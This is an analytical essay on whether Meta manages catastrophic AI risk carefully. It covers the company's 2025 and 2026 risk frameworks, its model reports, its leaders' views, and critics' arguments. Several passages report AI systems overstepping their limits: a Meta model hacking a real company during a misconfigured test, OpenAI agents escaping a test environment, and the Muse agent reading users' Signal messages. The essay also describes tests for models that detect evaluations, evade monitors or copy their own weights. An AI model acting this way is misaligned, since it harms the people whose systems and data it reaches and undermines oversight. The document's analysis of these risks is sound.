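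Clegg was right about Llama 2, but he did not rule out that later models would be dangerous. Bengio had already answered this argument that June. He said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it would take time, and he pointed to the decades in which governments had done little about climate change. Clegg's argument also weakens as models improve, and two years later Meta, which he had since left, was announcing that superintelligence was in sight.

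### Where Meta's leaders disagreed

| Speaker | Dismissed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Extinction; an accidental takeover; language models as a route to human-level AI; licences for training large models | Machines will become more intelligent than people; language models are unsafe |
| Zuckerberg | Doomsday talk, in 2017; existential risk from the next year's models, in 2024; a coordinated slowdown, in 2026 | Superintelligence is near and raises new safety concerns; some models may be too dangerous to release; outside evaluators are useful |
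| Clegg | Existential risk from the models of 2023 | More capable systems might raise different questions |

Of the three, only LeCun flatly ruled out extinction, and he did so while rejecting the technology Zuckerberg was staking the company on. Neither man combines LeCun's confidence about safety with Zuckerberg's forecast of superintelligence.

Alexandr Wang, who took over Meta's AI work in June 2025, had taken a more alarming view three months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons and treated losing control of it as a real possibility. They expected rival states to deter one another from racing for it by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and wanted governments to keep advanced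 chips and the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists.

Wang wrote this as head of Scale AI, so it does not commit Meta to anything. But it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's plan to deliver superintelligence to everyone, at least if that means publishing weights. Zuckerberg's 2025 promise to be careful about which models Meta releases is compatible with both views, because he could open the safer models and keep the dangerous ones closed. Whether he would do that depends on how Meta decides which models are dangerous.

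## How does Meta handle catastrophic risk in its own models now?

Meta has a written procedure for deciding which models are dangerous. It began as a promise to governments, and Meta published the first version in February 2025 and rewrote it in April 2026. The procedure is a better guide to the company's present position than LeCun's or Zuckerberg's remarks, because Meta's staff are supposed to apply it before every major release.

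### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable models of the day. Each company promised to publish a plan for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The plan had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

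The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. METR (2025), an American research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the plans of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers, and noted that there is no agreed definition of an "acceptable level" of risk. A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise while tolerating much more risk than its rivals.

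### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta published its plan on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Meta (2025) limited it to two fields, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Within them it listed six outcomes to prevent:

- an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, from start to finish
- automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software
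- widespread economic damage from automated scams that win victims' trust over time
- known weapons of medium impact in the hands of people with little or moderate skill
- known biological weapons of high impact in the hands of experts
- new kinds of biological weapon, made by experts with extensive resources

A danger had to meet four criteria to get on the list. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to it, the harm had to be devastating, existing tools had to be unable to cause it, and the damage had to be immediate or irreversible. The chatbot conversations with children fall well outside these criteria, and Meta handles such harms through other processes.

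Meta wrote threat scenarios for each outcome, describing how someone might use a model to cause it. Staff would test a model during training for the abilities that a scenario requires. If the model had those abilities, they would test further, for instance by comparing people who had the model with people who had only textbooks, the internet and existing AI. They would then give the model one of three ratings.

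A model was a "high" risk if it gave an attacker significant help with a scenario but did not make the scenario possible. Meta would not release such a model. It would limit access to a core research team and try to reduce the risk to "moderate", the level at which it allowed release.

A model was a "critical" risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the danger. Meta would pause development, limit access to a small number of experts, and look for other obstacles that would still stop an attacker. If it found some, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model's risk rating could drop to "high". Otherwise, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

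Two features made the critical rating hard to reach. First, "uniquely" meant that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. This is close to the idea of marginal risk and has the same weakness, because if a rival's model could already enable the scenario, Meta's would not qualify, however dangerous both were. Second, Meta could change the threshold after a model had crossed it. This had some justification, since each scenario covered only part of the path to a catastrophe, but Meta would be making the change when it had the most to lose by stopping.

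Meta gave no figures for these ratings, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to support them. It left the judgement to experts and senior managers.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first plan on 7 April 2026, a day before the company announced Muse Spark.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
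| "High" means | Significant help with a scenario, without making it possible | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| Response to "high" | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| "Critical" means | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
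| Response to "critical" | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" is a retreat in tone, but the two versions are closer in substance. Under the 2025 plan, Meta could resume work on a critical model once it had adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it may continue only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But the new document's table of thresholds sets a vaguer condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and a manager under pressure could rely on that phrase.

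Meta also made the plan stricter in some ways. "Substantially contribute" means that the model is a material factor in the outcome, so a model can now reach "high", or "critical" during development, even if other tools could do the same job. Meta also widened its definition of a frontier model. The 2025 plan's glossary covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence, which would have excluded a Meta model that only matched its rivals. The new definition covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as well as models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's earlier ones.

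In both versions, Meta promises to protect the weights of critical models, the most dangerous category, from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The protections for high-risk models, which are less dangerous, have no such condition.

Naming the decision-makers makes it easier to hold someone responsible, which was impossible with the chatbot standards. But Wang, whom Zuckerberg appointed Chief AI Officer in 2025, is in charge of building the models and can also approve their release, and he supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta says its internal governance staff review these practices and its board oversees compliance. It also promises to protect employees who report breaches of the framework, though it was still developing the procedure when it published the document.

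### The figures Meta now uses

Meta now gives some numerical thresholds, including for cyberattacks. Staff begin with simple practice exercises in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text. An exercise counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model solves 75% or more of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and blocks that deployment until it has run harder tests.

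This is a sensitive alarm. If a model succeeds with probability *s* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten is

P = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

which reaches 75% when *s* is only about 13%. A model that usually fails can therefore set off the alarm, as it should, since an attacker can also try many times. Reaching a confirmed "high" rating takes much more, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network without triggering standard defences.

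The example Meta gives for biological weapons is less reassuring. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER. When testers use known tricks to get round its refusals, the minimum falls to 40%. At that minimum, someone who made three independent attempts would get at least one unsafe answer with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

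Real attempts are not independent, and someone who gets an unsafe answer still has much to do before they have a weapon. Meta also says it may raise the minimum for more capable models and will keep monitoring after release. Even so, a safeguard that passes at 40% mostly delays a determined person rather than stopping them.

On paper, open-weight models must pass a harder test. Users can train refusals away, so Meta's testers must consider attackers who retrain the model, and must do some of that training themselves to find out what it can do. An open-weight model that depends on refusals to lower its risk from "high" to "moderate" should therefore fail. The rule will matter for the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta promised in August 2026.

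### Is loss of control covered?

Meta's 2026 framework covers loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world. The 2025 version mentioned deception only as something that might spoil test results, and LeCun had called an accidental loss of control preposterous.

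Meta asked which protections would have to fail before a catastrophe and set thresholds for two of them, rather than trying to list the possible catastrophes. The first is the ability to judge a model before deployment, which developers could lose if new capabilities appeared faster than they could test them, or if a model recognised a test and behaved better during it. The second is the ability to monitor a model in use, which a model could defeat by disabling the monitor or hiding what it does.

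The tests have two stages. Meta first checks for basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, performing differently on a safety test when prompted to, or carrying out a hidden side task without spoiling the main one. A model that shows any of them goes on to harder tests, which check, among other things, whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer who improves Meta's AI, or consistently evade detection by monitors. If Meta cannot rule out that a model could evade detection, it treats the model as able to.

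Meta's staff now have to look for abilities that would let a model deceive the people overseeing it, which addresses part of the concern that Bengio and Russell raised. The company also promised to publish a "model spec" for each frontier model, setting out how it should behave, including that it should accept being shut down. Meta had kept this kind of rule internal for its chatbots.

Some limits are lenient, though. Once a model passes the first stage, Meta's illustrative criteria are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test where a higher score is presumably worse.

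Meta has not yet set thresholds for two other failures, which include the outcomes that pessimists fear most. One is that people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer overrule it. The other is that a model escapes its maker's control, for example by copying its own weights or acquiring money and computers. Meta lists both as subjects for research because it does not think the available tests are good enough.

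### The reports on the Muse models

Under the new framework, Meta publishes a report on each frontier model it releases. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, staff judged that the remaining risk from using the model in the Meta AI assistant was acceptable in all three fields. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's summary for the public, was more definite about loss of control, saying the tests "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomous abilities needed to pose such risks. Testing can support that conclusion, but "confirm" is a strong word given that Meta's own framework describes the field as nascent.

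Meta then released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that runs several copies of the model on one problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave it the same ratings. Such a check is useful because a developer can make a model more capable without retraining it and might otherwise skip the tests.

Meta applied the new thresholds to its July 2026 release. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta's staff rated the model "high" before safeguards, except for loss of control, which they rated "moderate or lower". They concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every field, and Meta released the model. The company thus publicly reported a dangerous level of ability in one of its own models, which it never had to do with LLaMA. But Meta also chose the tests, ran or commissioned them, and decided that the safeguards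 were good enough.

### A test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026, less than four weeks after that report, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in the other company's service.

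Meta did not name the hacked company. The technology publication The Information, which broke the story, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered that company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. It said that Meta's model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quoted an unnamed source saying that tests have to become much more complex as models improve, which leaves room for mistakes.

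According to Irregular, Meta's model used access that people had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out of an isolated test in July. The breach is therefore better evidence of weak containment than of a model slipping out of control. Meta was responsible for choosing and checking the contractor. The LLaMA leak also came about through outsiders to whom the company had given access.

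Meta's framework has staff measure a model's abilities before adding safeguards, sometimes after training it never to refuse a request, to find out the worst it could do. During those tests, containing the model may be the main protection for everyone else. But the framework's section on test environments is about getting accurate results and sets no standard for containment.

Irregular said that no problems remained open and that it was writing a paper on running such tests safely. Meta said it was investigating and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". Meta's framework requires it to update a model's report promptly if a major incident or other change in circumstances alters the risk assessment.

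### The Muse agent

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks using the apps and files on people's devices. It shares a name with the Muse models but is a consumer product. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed this release over safety and security, though his word is the only evidence for that reason.

The agent still had serious faults after the extra months. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by the agent, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Muse sent one employee the balances of two bank accounts that he said were not his. It reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not remember giving Muse access to other apps.

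Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called these isolated incidents and said that many of the messages were hallucinations. Hallucination is a plausible explanation for the bank balances, because a language model can easily invent a bank's name and a sum. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had shown people other users' data or made it up, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the investigation, *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*.

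Hallucination cannot explain the Signal messages. Reuters reproduced the problem with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On Android phones, Muse read the messages through a permission to see notifications, obtained during set-up. On Macs, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. Roberts said Muse can reach other apps only with permissions users explicitly grant, but a Meta employee had found the Android permission switched on by default. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called the launch "technologically reckless".

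In November 2026 Austin Knudsen, the attorney general of Montana, opened an inquiry with other states into how Muse handles personal data. Meta has 30 days to answer his formal demand for information, according to *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*, a report by the local radio station 96.7 KISS FM. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) describes the inquiry as a response to reports that Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. Opening an inquiry does not establish that these reports are true, and Reuters could not confirm the claim about bank balances.

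Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a softer approach. Before the British launch, it told Meta that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The ICO announced in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

### Refusing one agreement and signing another

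Meta has been more willing to make promises it can interpret for itself than to accept outside rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and that this overreach would hold back AI development in Europe.

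Others besides Kaplan found the rules unclear, and a company can obey the Act without signing. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI, Musk's AI company, accepted the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most powerful models are expected to assess several severe risks, including loss of control. Meta's own framework did not cover loss of control until nine months later.

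In September 2026 Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor would address the main gap in Meta's framework, which is that the company evaluates its own work. But the accord has no legal force, so its value depends on what the companies let the auditors see.

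### How outsiders grade Meta

The best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on eight companies, and a panel of independent experts graded each one on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The overall grade is the average of these six grades.

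Meta got a D, as did xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, so Meta trailed the three leaders because of its grades in other areas.

The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its president is Tegmark, who debated against LeCun in Toronto. The experts' grades are also judgements based largely on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Meta had published much less about its risk testing at that point than it did in 2026. The grade does not reflect the April framework, the reports on the Muse models or the August breach.

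## Do these episodes show that Meta takes too little care for catastrophic risk to be managed?

Pessimists have a low opinion of Meta, but they have written less about the three episodes than one might expect. The fullest statement of their broader case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a response to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that it comes closer than anything else to a "canonical case for AI doom".

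### What pessimists have written about Meta

Three essays in the book's online supplement deal with how carefully companies work, but none mentions Galactica, the LLaMA leak or the chatbot standards. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight controls before crashes that killed 346 people. Their AI examples are xAI, whose chatbot Grok had identified itself as Adolf Hitler, and Anthropic, which they accuse of changing its voluntary safety commitments when it could not meet them.

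*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* discusses Meta only through LeCun, whose plan for submissive machines it describes as so short on specifics that it is hard to criticise.

Online discussions of AI risk cover Meta more, but they too have often focused on LeCun's remarks. Of the three episodes, the chatbot standards seem to have drawn the strongest reaction. Yudkowsky condemned them on social media when they became public. But commentators worried about AI treated the rules mainly as disgraceful in themselves, not as a step towards catastrophe, and gave Meta some credit for writing its policy down.

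Most public criticism of Galactica and the leak came from people worried about fake science, spam and fraud. Clark's warning that someone might find a dangerous ability in a leaked model was a partial exception. Of Meta's episodes, pessimists therefore mainly cite the chatbot rules as evidence, and even then they more often imply the inference than state it.

### Why the strongest pessimists need Meta least

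Yudkowsky and Soares write in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect* that nobody, however cautious, could build a superintelligent system safely with present methods. This gives them a reason not to rest their case on any one company's record, since carelessness would only make a bad situation slightly worse.

A simple model makes the point clearer. Let *a* be the chance that a sufficiently careful developer could build such a system safely, and *c* the chance that the developer is that careful. If a careless developer always fails, then

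P(safe) = a × c

Raising *c* from 20% to 90% increases the chance of safety from 0.2% to 0.9% for someone who puts *a* at 1%, and from 18% to 81% for someone who puts *a* at 90%. Evidence about Meta's care should therefore matter most to people who think the technical problem is solvable, though they are often the least inclined to bring up extinction when a chatbot misbehaves.

The same essay does offer a standard for judging a company. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who take a danger seriously investigate every surprise in detail, because disasters often grow out of several small malfunctions. Their example is American aviation, where investigators publish reports of nearly 200 pages after an accident, and in one they traced an engine failure to a crack in a single fan blade. Air traffic controllers there handle more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident for every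 twenty million flight hours.

Meta falls well short of that standard. Pineau and Taylor explained the Galactica episode informally, a year later. Meta does not appear to have published a detailed account of the leak, or of how the passages on children got into the chatbot standards. The standard is harsh for a research demo that hurt nobody, since few companies would publish an investigation of one. It is fairer for the chatbots, because a confused man died on his way to meet one and Meta declined to comment.

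### How much one episode can reveal

An accident is evidence of carelessness only if careful companies have such accidents less often. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief, puts this in terms of odds:

odds of carelessness after = odds before × P(episode | careless) ÷ P(episode | careful)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that Meta is careless, and thinks a careless company had a 40% chance of such an episode and a careful one 20%. After the episode, the odds that Meta is careless become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. If a careful company had only a 2% chance, they become 20 to 1, or 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why how embarrassing an episode was matters less than how surprising it would be at a careful company.

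### Galactica as evidence of overconfidence

Critics saw Galactica as proof that Meta trusted its model too much. Vice reported that some of the citations Galactica invented named real authors and linked to code repositories that did not exist, which makes LeCun's promise of "relevant references" look rash.

In Meta's defence, Galactica was a research demo that carried warnings, and the team took it down within two days. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) added that similarly powerful models were already freely available, with no visible flood of fake news. Scientists who lost Galactica might turn to general models that were even less accurate.

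The best comparison is with OpenAI, which released ChatGPT to everyone two weeks after Galactica. ChatGPT had the same tendency to make things up. OpenAI took a similar risk even though its head, Sam Altman, had voiced the pessimists' worry. Before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI had trained its model further and promised less, but it made much the same decision to let the public find the faults. Galactica is therefore little help in telling careless companies from careful ones.

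The episode bears on catastrophic risk only if Meta is likely to launch a dangerous model despite its own test results. One piece of evidence for this is that Meta advertised references as a feature although its own team had measured how often they were wrong. Meta's 2026 framework ties releases to test results, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would abide by a result that required a long delay.

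### The leak as evidence that Meta cannot keep control of weights

The LLaMA leak looks more relevant to catastrophic risk than a bad demo, because a company that loses the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake. The charge is that Meta could not keep control of its own model. Al-Sibai's *Loose Lips* gives the innocent explanation that someone with approved access passed the files on. Meta had decided to share the weights and misjudged how far it could trust the recipients.

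The Decoder's headline on the leak called secure deployment "more of a pipe dream", but its article explained that OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could control how people used the model and filter requests. Meta could have done the same with LLaMA instead of giving out the model files.

The leak would be evidence about catastrophic risk if Meta were likely to protect a dangerous model as loosely as it protected LLaMA. We can't tell from this episode whether it would, because Meta thought LLaMA was harmless enough to share with strangers. The known consequences were ugly but limited. For example, GNET reported that altered models on 4chan repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories.

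Companies that worry more about AI also have security problems. After a leak involving Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged that Anthropic's security did not appear good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. If a company that takes the danger seriously can still have a leak, then a leak is weaker evidence that a company doesn't take it seriously.

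Meta's later policy is better evidence of how much care it takes than the leak is. Within five months of the leak, the company was letting anyone who accepted a licence download Llama 2. Since then, the main question about Meta's weights has been whether its leaders will recognise a model they should not publish, and better security does not settle that.

### The chatbot rules as evidence that leaders overruled safety staff

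In the chatbot case, Meta's leaders are accused of putting engagement ahead of their own safety staff's advice. One expert consulted by Tech Policy Press called the product "technologically predatory companionship" and said it was designed that way. Stone's explanation, that erroneous examples got into the document, is the most innocent one. Politics may also explain some entries, though not those about children. The Decoder pointed out that Meta was hiring a right-wing activist at the time in response to complaints about "woke AI", which might account for the tolerance of racist arguments.

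There is good evidence that staff objected. In messages from 2024, they warned against romances between adults and childlike characters, and against offering companion chatbots to young people.

The evidence that leaders overruled staff is more mixed. Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with his staff about childlike characters, but the company then failed to carry out the instruction. He reportedly refused their request for parental controls, though that account is second-hand. No objection to the rule that allowed romance with a child has come to light, and Global News reported that the company's chief ethicist was among those who approved the document. The claim that leaders overruled staff therefore fits the dispute over parental controls better than it fits the rule that caused the scandal.

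For catastrophic risk, the approvals are in one way more troubling than if executives had overruled the safety team. A team that is overruled knows something is wrong, and its members can resign, complain or talk to a journalist. Nobody raises an alarm when the people whose job is to object sign the document. Meta's reviewers either read the passages and accepted them, which was bad judgement, or signed without reading them, which made the review a formality. Either fault could recur when Meta assesses a dangerous model.

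How likely that is depends on who decides. The managers who can approve a release under Meta's 2026 framework ultimately answer to Zuckerberg, who holds most of the shareholders' votes. His reported remark about having missed out on Snapchat and TikTok expresses a fear of losing to competitors, and the same fear could push a company to release a powerful model too soon.

The privacy group EPIC criticised Meta for shifting its risk assessments from human staff to AI. It also described user-made chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists, gave fabricated licence numbers and promised confidentiality that Meta's terms did not provide. EPIC was concerned with consumers, not with weapons or loss of control, but a company that automates its checks on ordinary products may be tempted to do the same for those risks.

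Of the three episodes, the chatbot rules are the strongest evidence of carelessness, although the harm involved is the furthest from catastrophe. A careful company might well have launched a disappointing demo like Galactica, and it might have trusted the wrong researcher with LLaMA. But it would be very unlikely to write rules for how romantic a chatbot may be with a child and then have its chief ethicist approve them.

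### Did the leaders' dismissal of extinction matter?

Critics who quote LeCun or Zuckerberg alongside the episodes often suggest that Meta's leaders cut corners because they think there is nothing to fear, and so will keep cutting them. A sceptic can answer that the quotations only change how people see the events, so that a failure that would seem ordinary at another company looks like contempt at Meta.

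To show that the carelessness was principled, a critic has to connect the belief with the conduct. The connection is clear for the release of weights, because Zuckerberg has argued that openness makes AI safer and Meta has acted on that view. It is weak for Galactica, since LeCun was dismissing complaints about misuse, not about extinction. There is no sign of a connection for the chatbots. Zuckerberg reportedly complained that the product was dull and that rivals were getting ahead, and an executive who was very worried about superintelligence could make the same complaints.

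The timing also counts against the idea that dismissal of risk explains the chatbot rules. At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks" (Fortune, 2025). The passages about children were still in force then, or had been until very recently. Meta cut them only after Reuters asked about them in August, so Zuckerberg's public concern had not led the company to find the problem.

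LeCun's views are an even poorer guide to the company. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that he had clashed with Meta's leadership over research direction before he left. He also led research, while the product teams made the chatbots.

His reassurances still matter because some of them were predictions about what developers would do. In 2023 he called language models hard to control and said they were not the type of system "that we are going to give agency to". He also said companies would not connect such systems to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of Truth Terminal, a language model that someone connected to the internet, prompted in a loop and allowed to post whatever it produced on Twitter. They also point to the many companies that were building agents by 2025.

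By September 2026 Meta was one of them, with an agent that could read messages in its users' other apps. LeCun had left by then, and the agent does have limits, but his argument against alarm relied on companies holding back, and Meta did not. This is better evidence against his dismissal of the risk than any of the three episodes, because it tests something he predicted.

### Would the episodes weigh the same at a worried company?

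Anthropic is the natural comparison, since its leaders often speak of catastrophe. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and two colleagues publicly supported him. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more worried they are. He said companies build AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

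Such candour does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares this with the standard for bridges, where engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, because his figure is a guess and the engineers' limit rests on long experience, but no engineer would build a bridge on such a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem as ordinary optimism combined with terrible consequences, and do not think that AI companies have "especially reckless people at the helm".

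If Meta's leaders had sounded like Amodei, the same events would probably have drawn different accusations, even though Meta would have been about as careless in each case. People would have called the chatbot rules hypocritical instead of typical. The leak would have looked worse, because a company that believed its weights might become dangerous would have had more reason to guard them. Galactica would have looked much as ChatGPT did.

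It does have some practical value when a company's leaders voice worry about catastrophic risk. Hubinger and Marks could agree with a departing colleague in public, which is presumably harder at a company whose chief scientist has called the idea preposterous. Leaders' opinions also affect what governments do. Platformer accused Meta of "aggressive lobbying against state-level AI regulations". Other companies lobby too, but a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to accept outside control, which is one of the few remedies for careless management.

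### Does harm from a product predict a catastrophe?

Many people who were angry about the chatbots would reject the pessimists' use of the episode as evidence about catastrophic risk. Silverman's *Why Did Meta's AI Policy Let Chatbots Have 'Sensual' Conversations With Kids?* (2025) urged readers to "forget the AI apocalypse" because chatbots were already doing damage. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* complained from the other side that some political actors treat child safety as a way into a wider war on AI. Such motives may exist, but they do not affect whether carelessness about chatbots is evidence of carelessness about catastrophic risk.

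A more substantial objection is that executives have stronger reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since it would kill them too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with examples of inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, a chemist, poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. Self-interest protects only people who judge the danger correctly, and these men did not. The examples show that such misjudgments can happen, but they don't establish how common they are.

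The pair also argue more generally that when a capable company looks incompetent at something that is not central to its profits, it often is. Their example is banks, which still demand short passwords full of odd characters, although long passwords made of ordinary words are harder for a machine to guess. The man who wrote the American guidelines behind the practice apologised for it in 2017.

This explanation fits the leak, since Meta made no money from keeping LLaMA private. It does not fit the chatbots, which were close to the centre of Meta's business, and Meta's wish for people to use them more seems to have worked against safety. Preventing a distant catastrophe earns a company nothing directly, so the bank example suggests that Meta would neglect it. However, Meta now pays outside firms to test its models and publishes long reports on the results, which a company wholly indifferent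 to catastrophic risk would not do.

One of those tests is the closest thing to direct evidence. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that its model had broken into another company during a misconfigured cybersecurity test. As with the leak, Meta had relied on outsiders and had not caught their mistake in time. So at least one weakness from the earlier episodes has recurred in the area pessimists worry about, though no serious harm has been reported.

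### Does it count that Meta reversed course?

Meta's defenders can point out that it took Galactica down in two days and corrected the passages on romance with children. But Meta did not correct course after the LLaMA leak, and went on to give its weights away more freely.

Critics reply that Meta changes only when others catch it. A letter published by the Office of Senator Markey makes this complaint about the chatbot standards, which Meta used internally and did not change until the press became involved. The letter calls it "inexplicable" that the passages were ever in the document.

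But Meta has sometimes held products back on its own initiative. It held back a chatbot in 2025 after its own tests went badly, and Zuckerberg says it delayed the Muse agent for months. The public learned of the first case through a lawsuit and has only Zuckerberg's word for the reason behind the second. There may be other cases that nobody has heard about, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to launch. Bad launches are more visible than cancelled ones, which makes any company look more careless than it is.

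Fixing failures after the public learns of them is still a poor safeguard against catastrophe, because it depends on outsiders being able to see the failure and the company being able to undo it. Reporters could see what a chatbot wrote, and Meta could change it the same week. Neither condition would hold for a model that behaved well in tests, concealed what it could do, and was already on thousands of private computers. Meta would have to catch such a fault before release, and the three episodes contain no example of it doing so.

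### One company is not the whole industry

The three episodes made headlines, so they are not a fair sample of the hundreds of AI decisions Meta has made since 2022. The sample also leaves out any equally bad decisions that never became public.

Even a complete record of Meta's conduct would describe only one company, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) lists DeepSeek and xAI alongside Meta among the worst performers in the Future of Life Institute's index. Pessimists conclude that the whole industry is careless. If they are right, Meta's episodes add little, because xAI and Anthropic can already illustrate the point. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, citing Volkswagen, Boeing and xAI, that companies that cut corners often remain competitive, so the market will not necessarily drive them out of business.

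One careless company could cause catastrophic harm if it had a sufficiently capable model. If five companies reach that point and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. On this reasoning, Meta's record matters even if every other developer behaves well, as long as Meta keeps up with them, and its 2026 models suggest that it can.

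Nobody outside the companies can currently force the least careful one to improve. Governments test some models before release, but as Transformer noted, a company doesn't have to follow the testers' advice. Meta can also affect safety without building a dangerous system itself. If Marks is right that his colleagues keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors, a rival with Meta's reputation gives them a reason to hurry.
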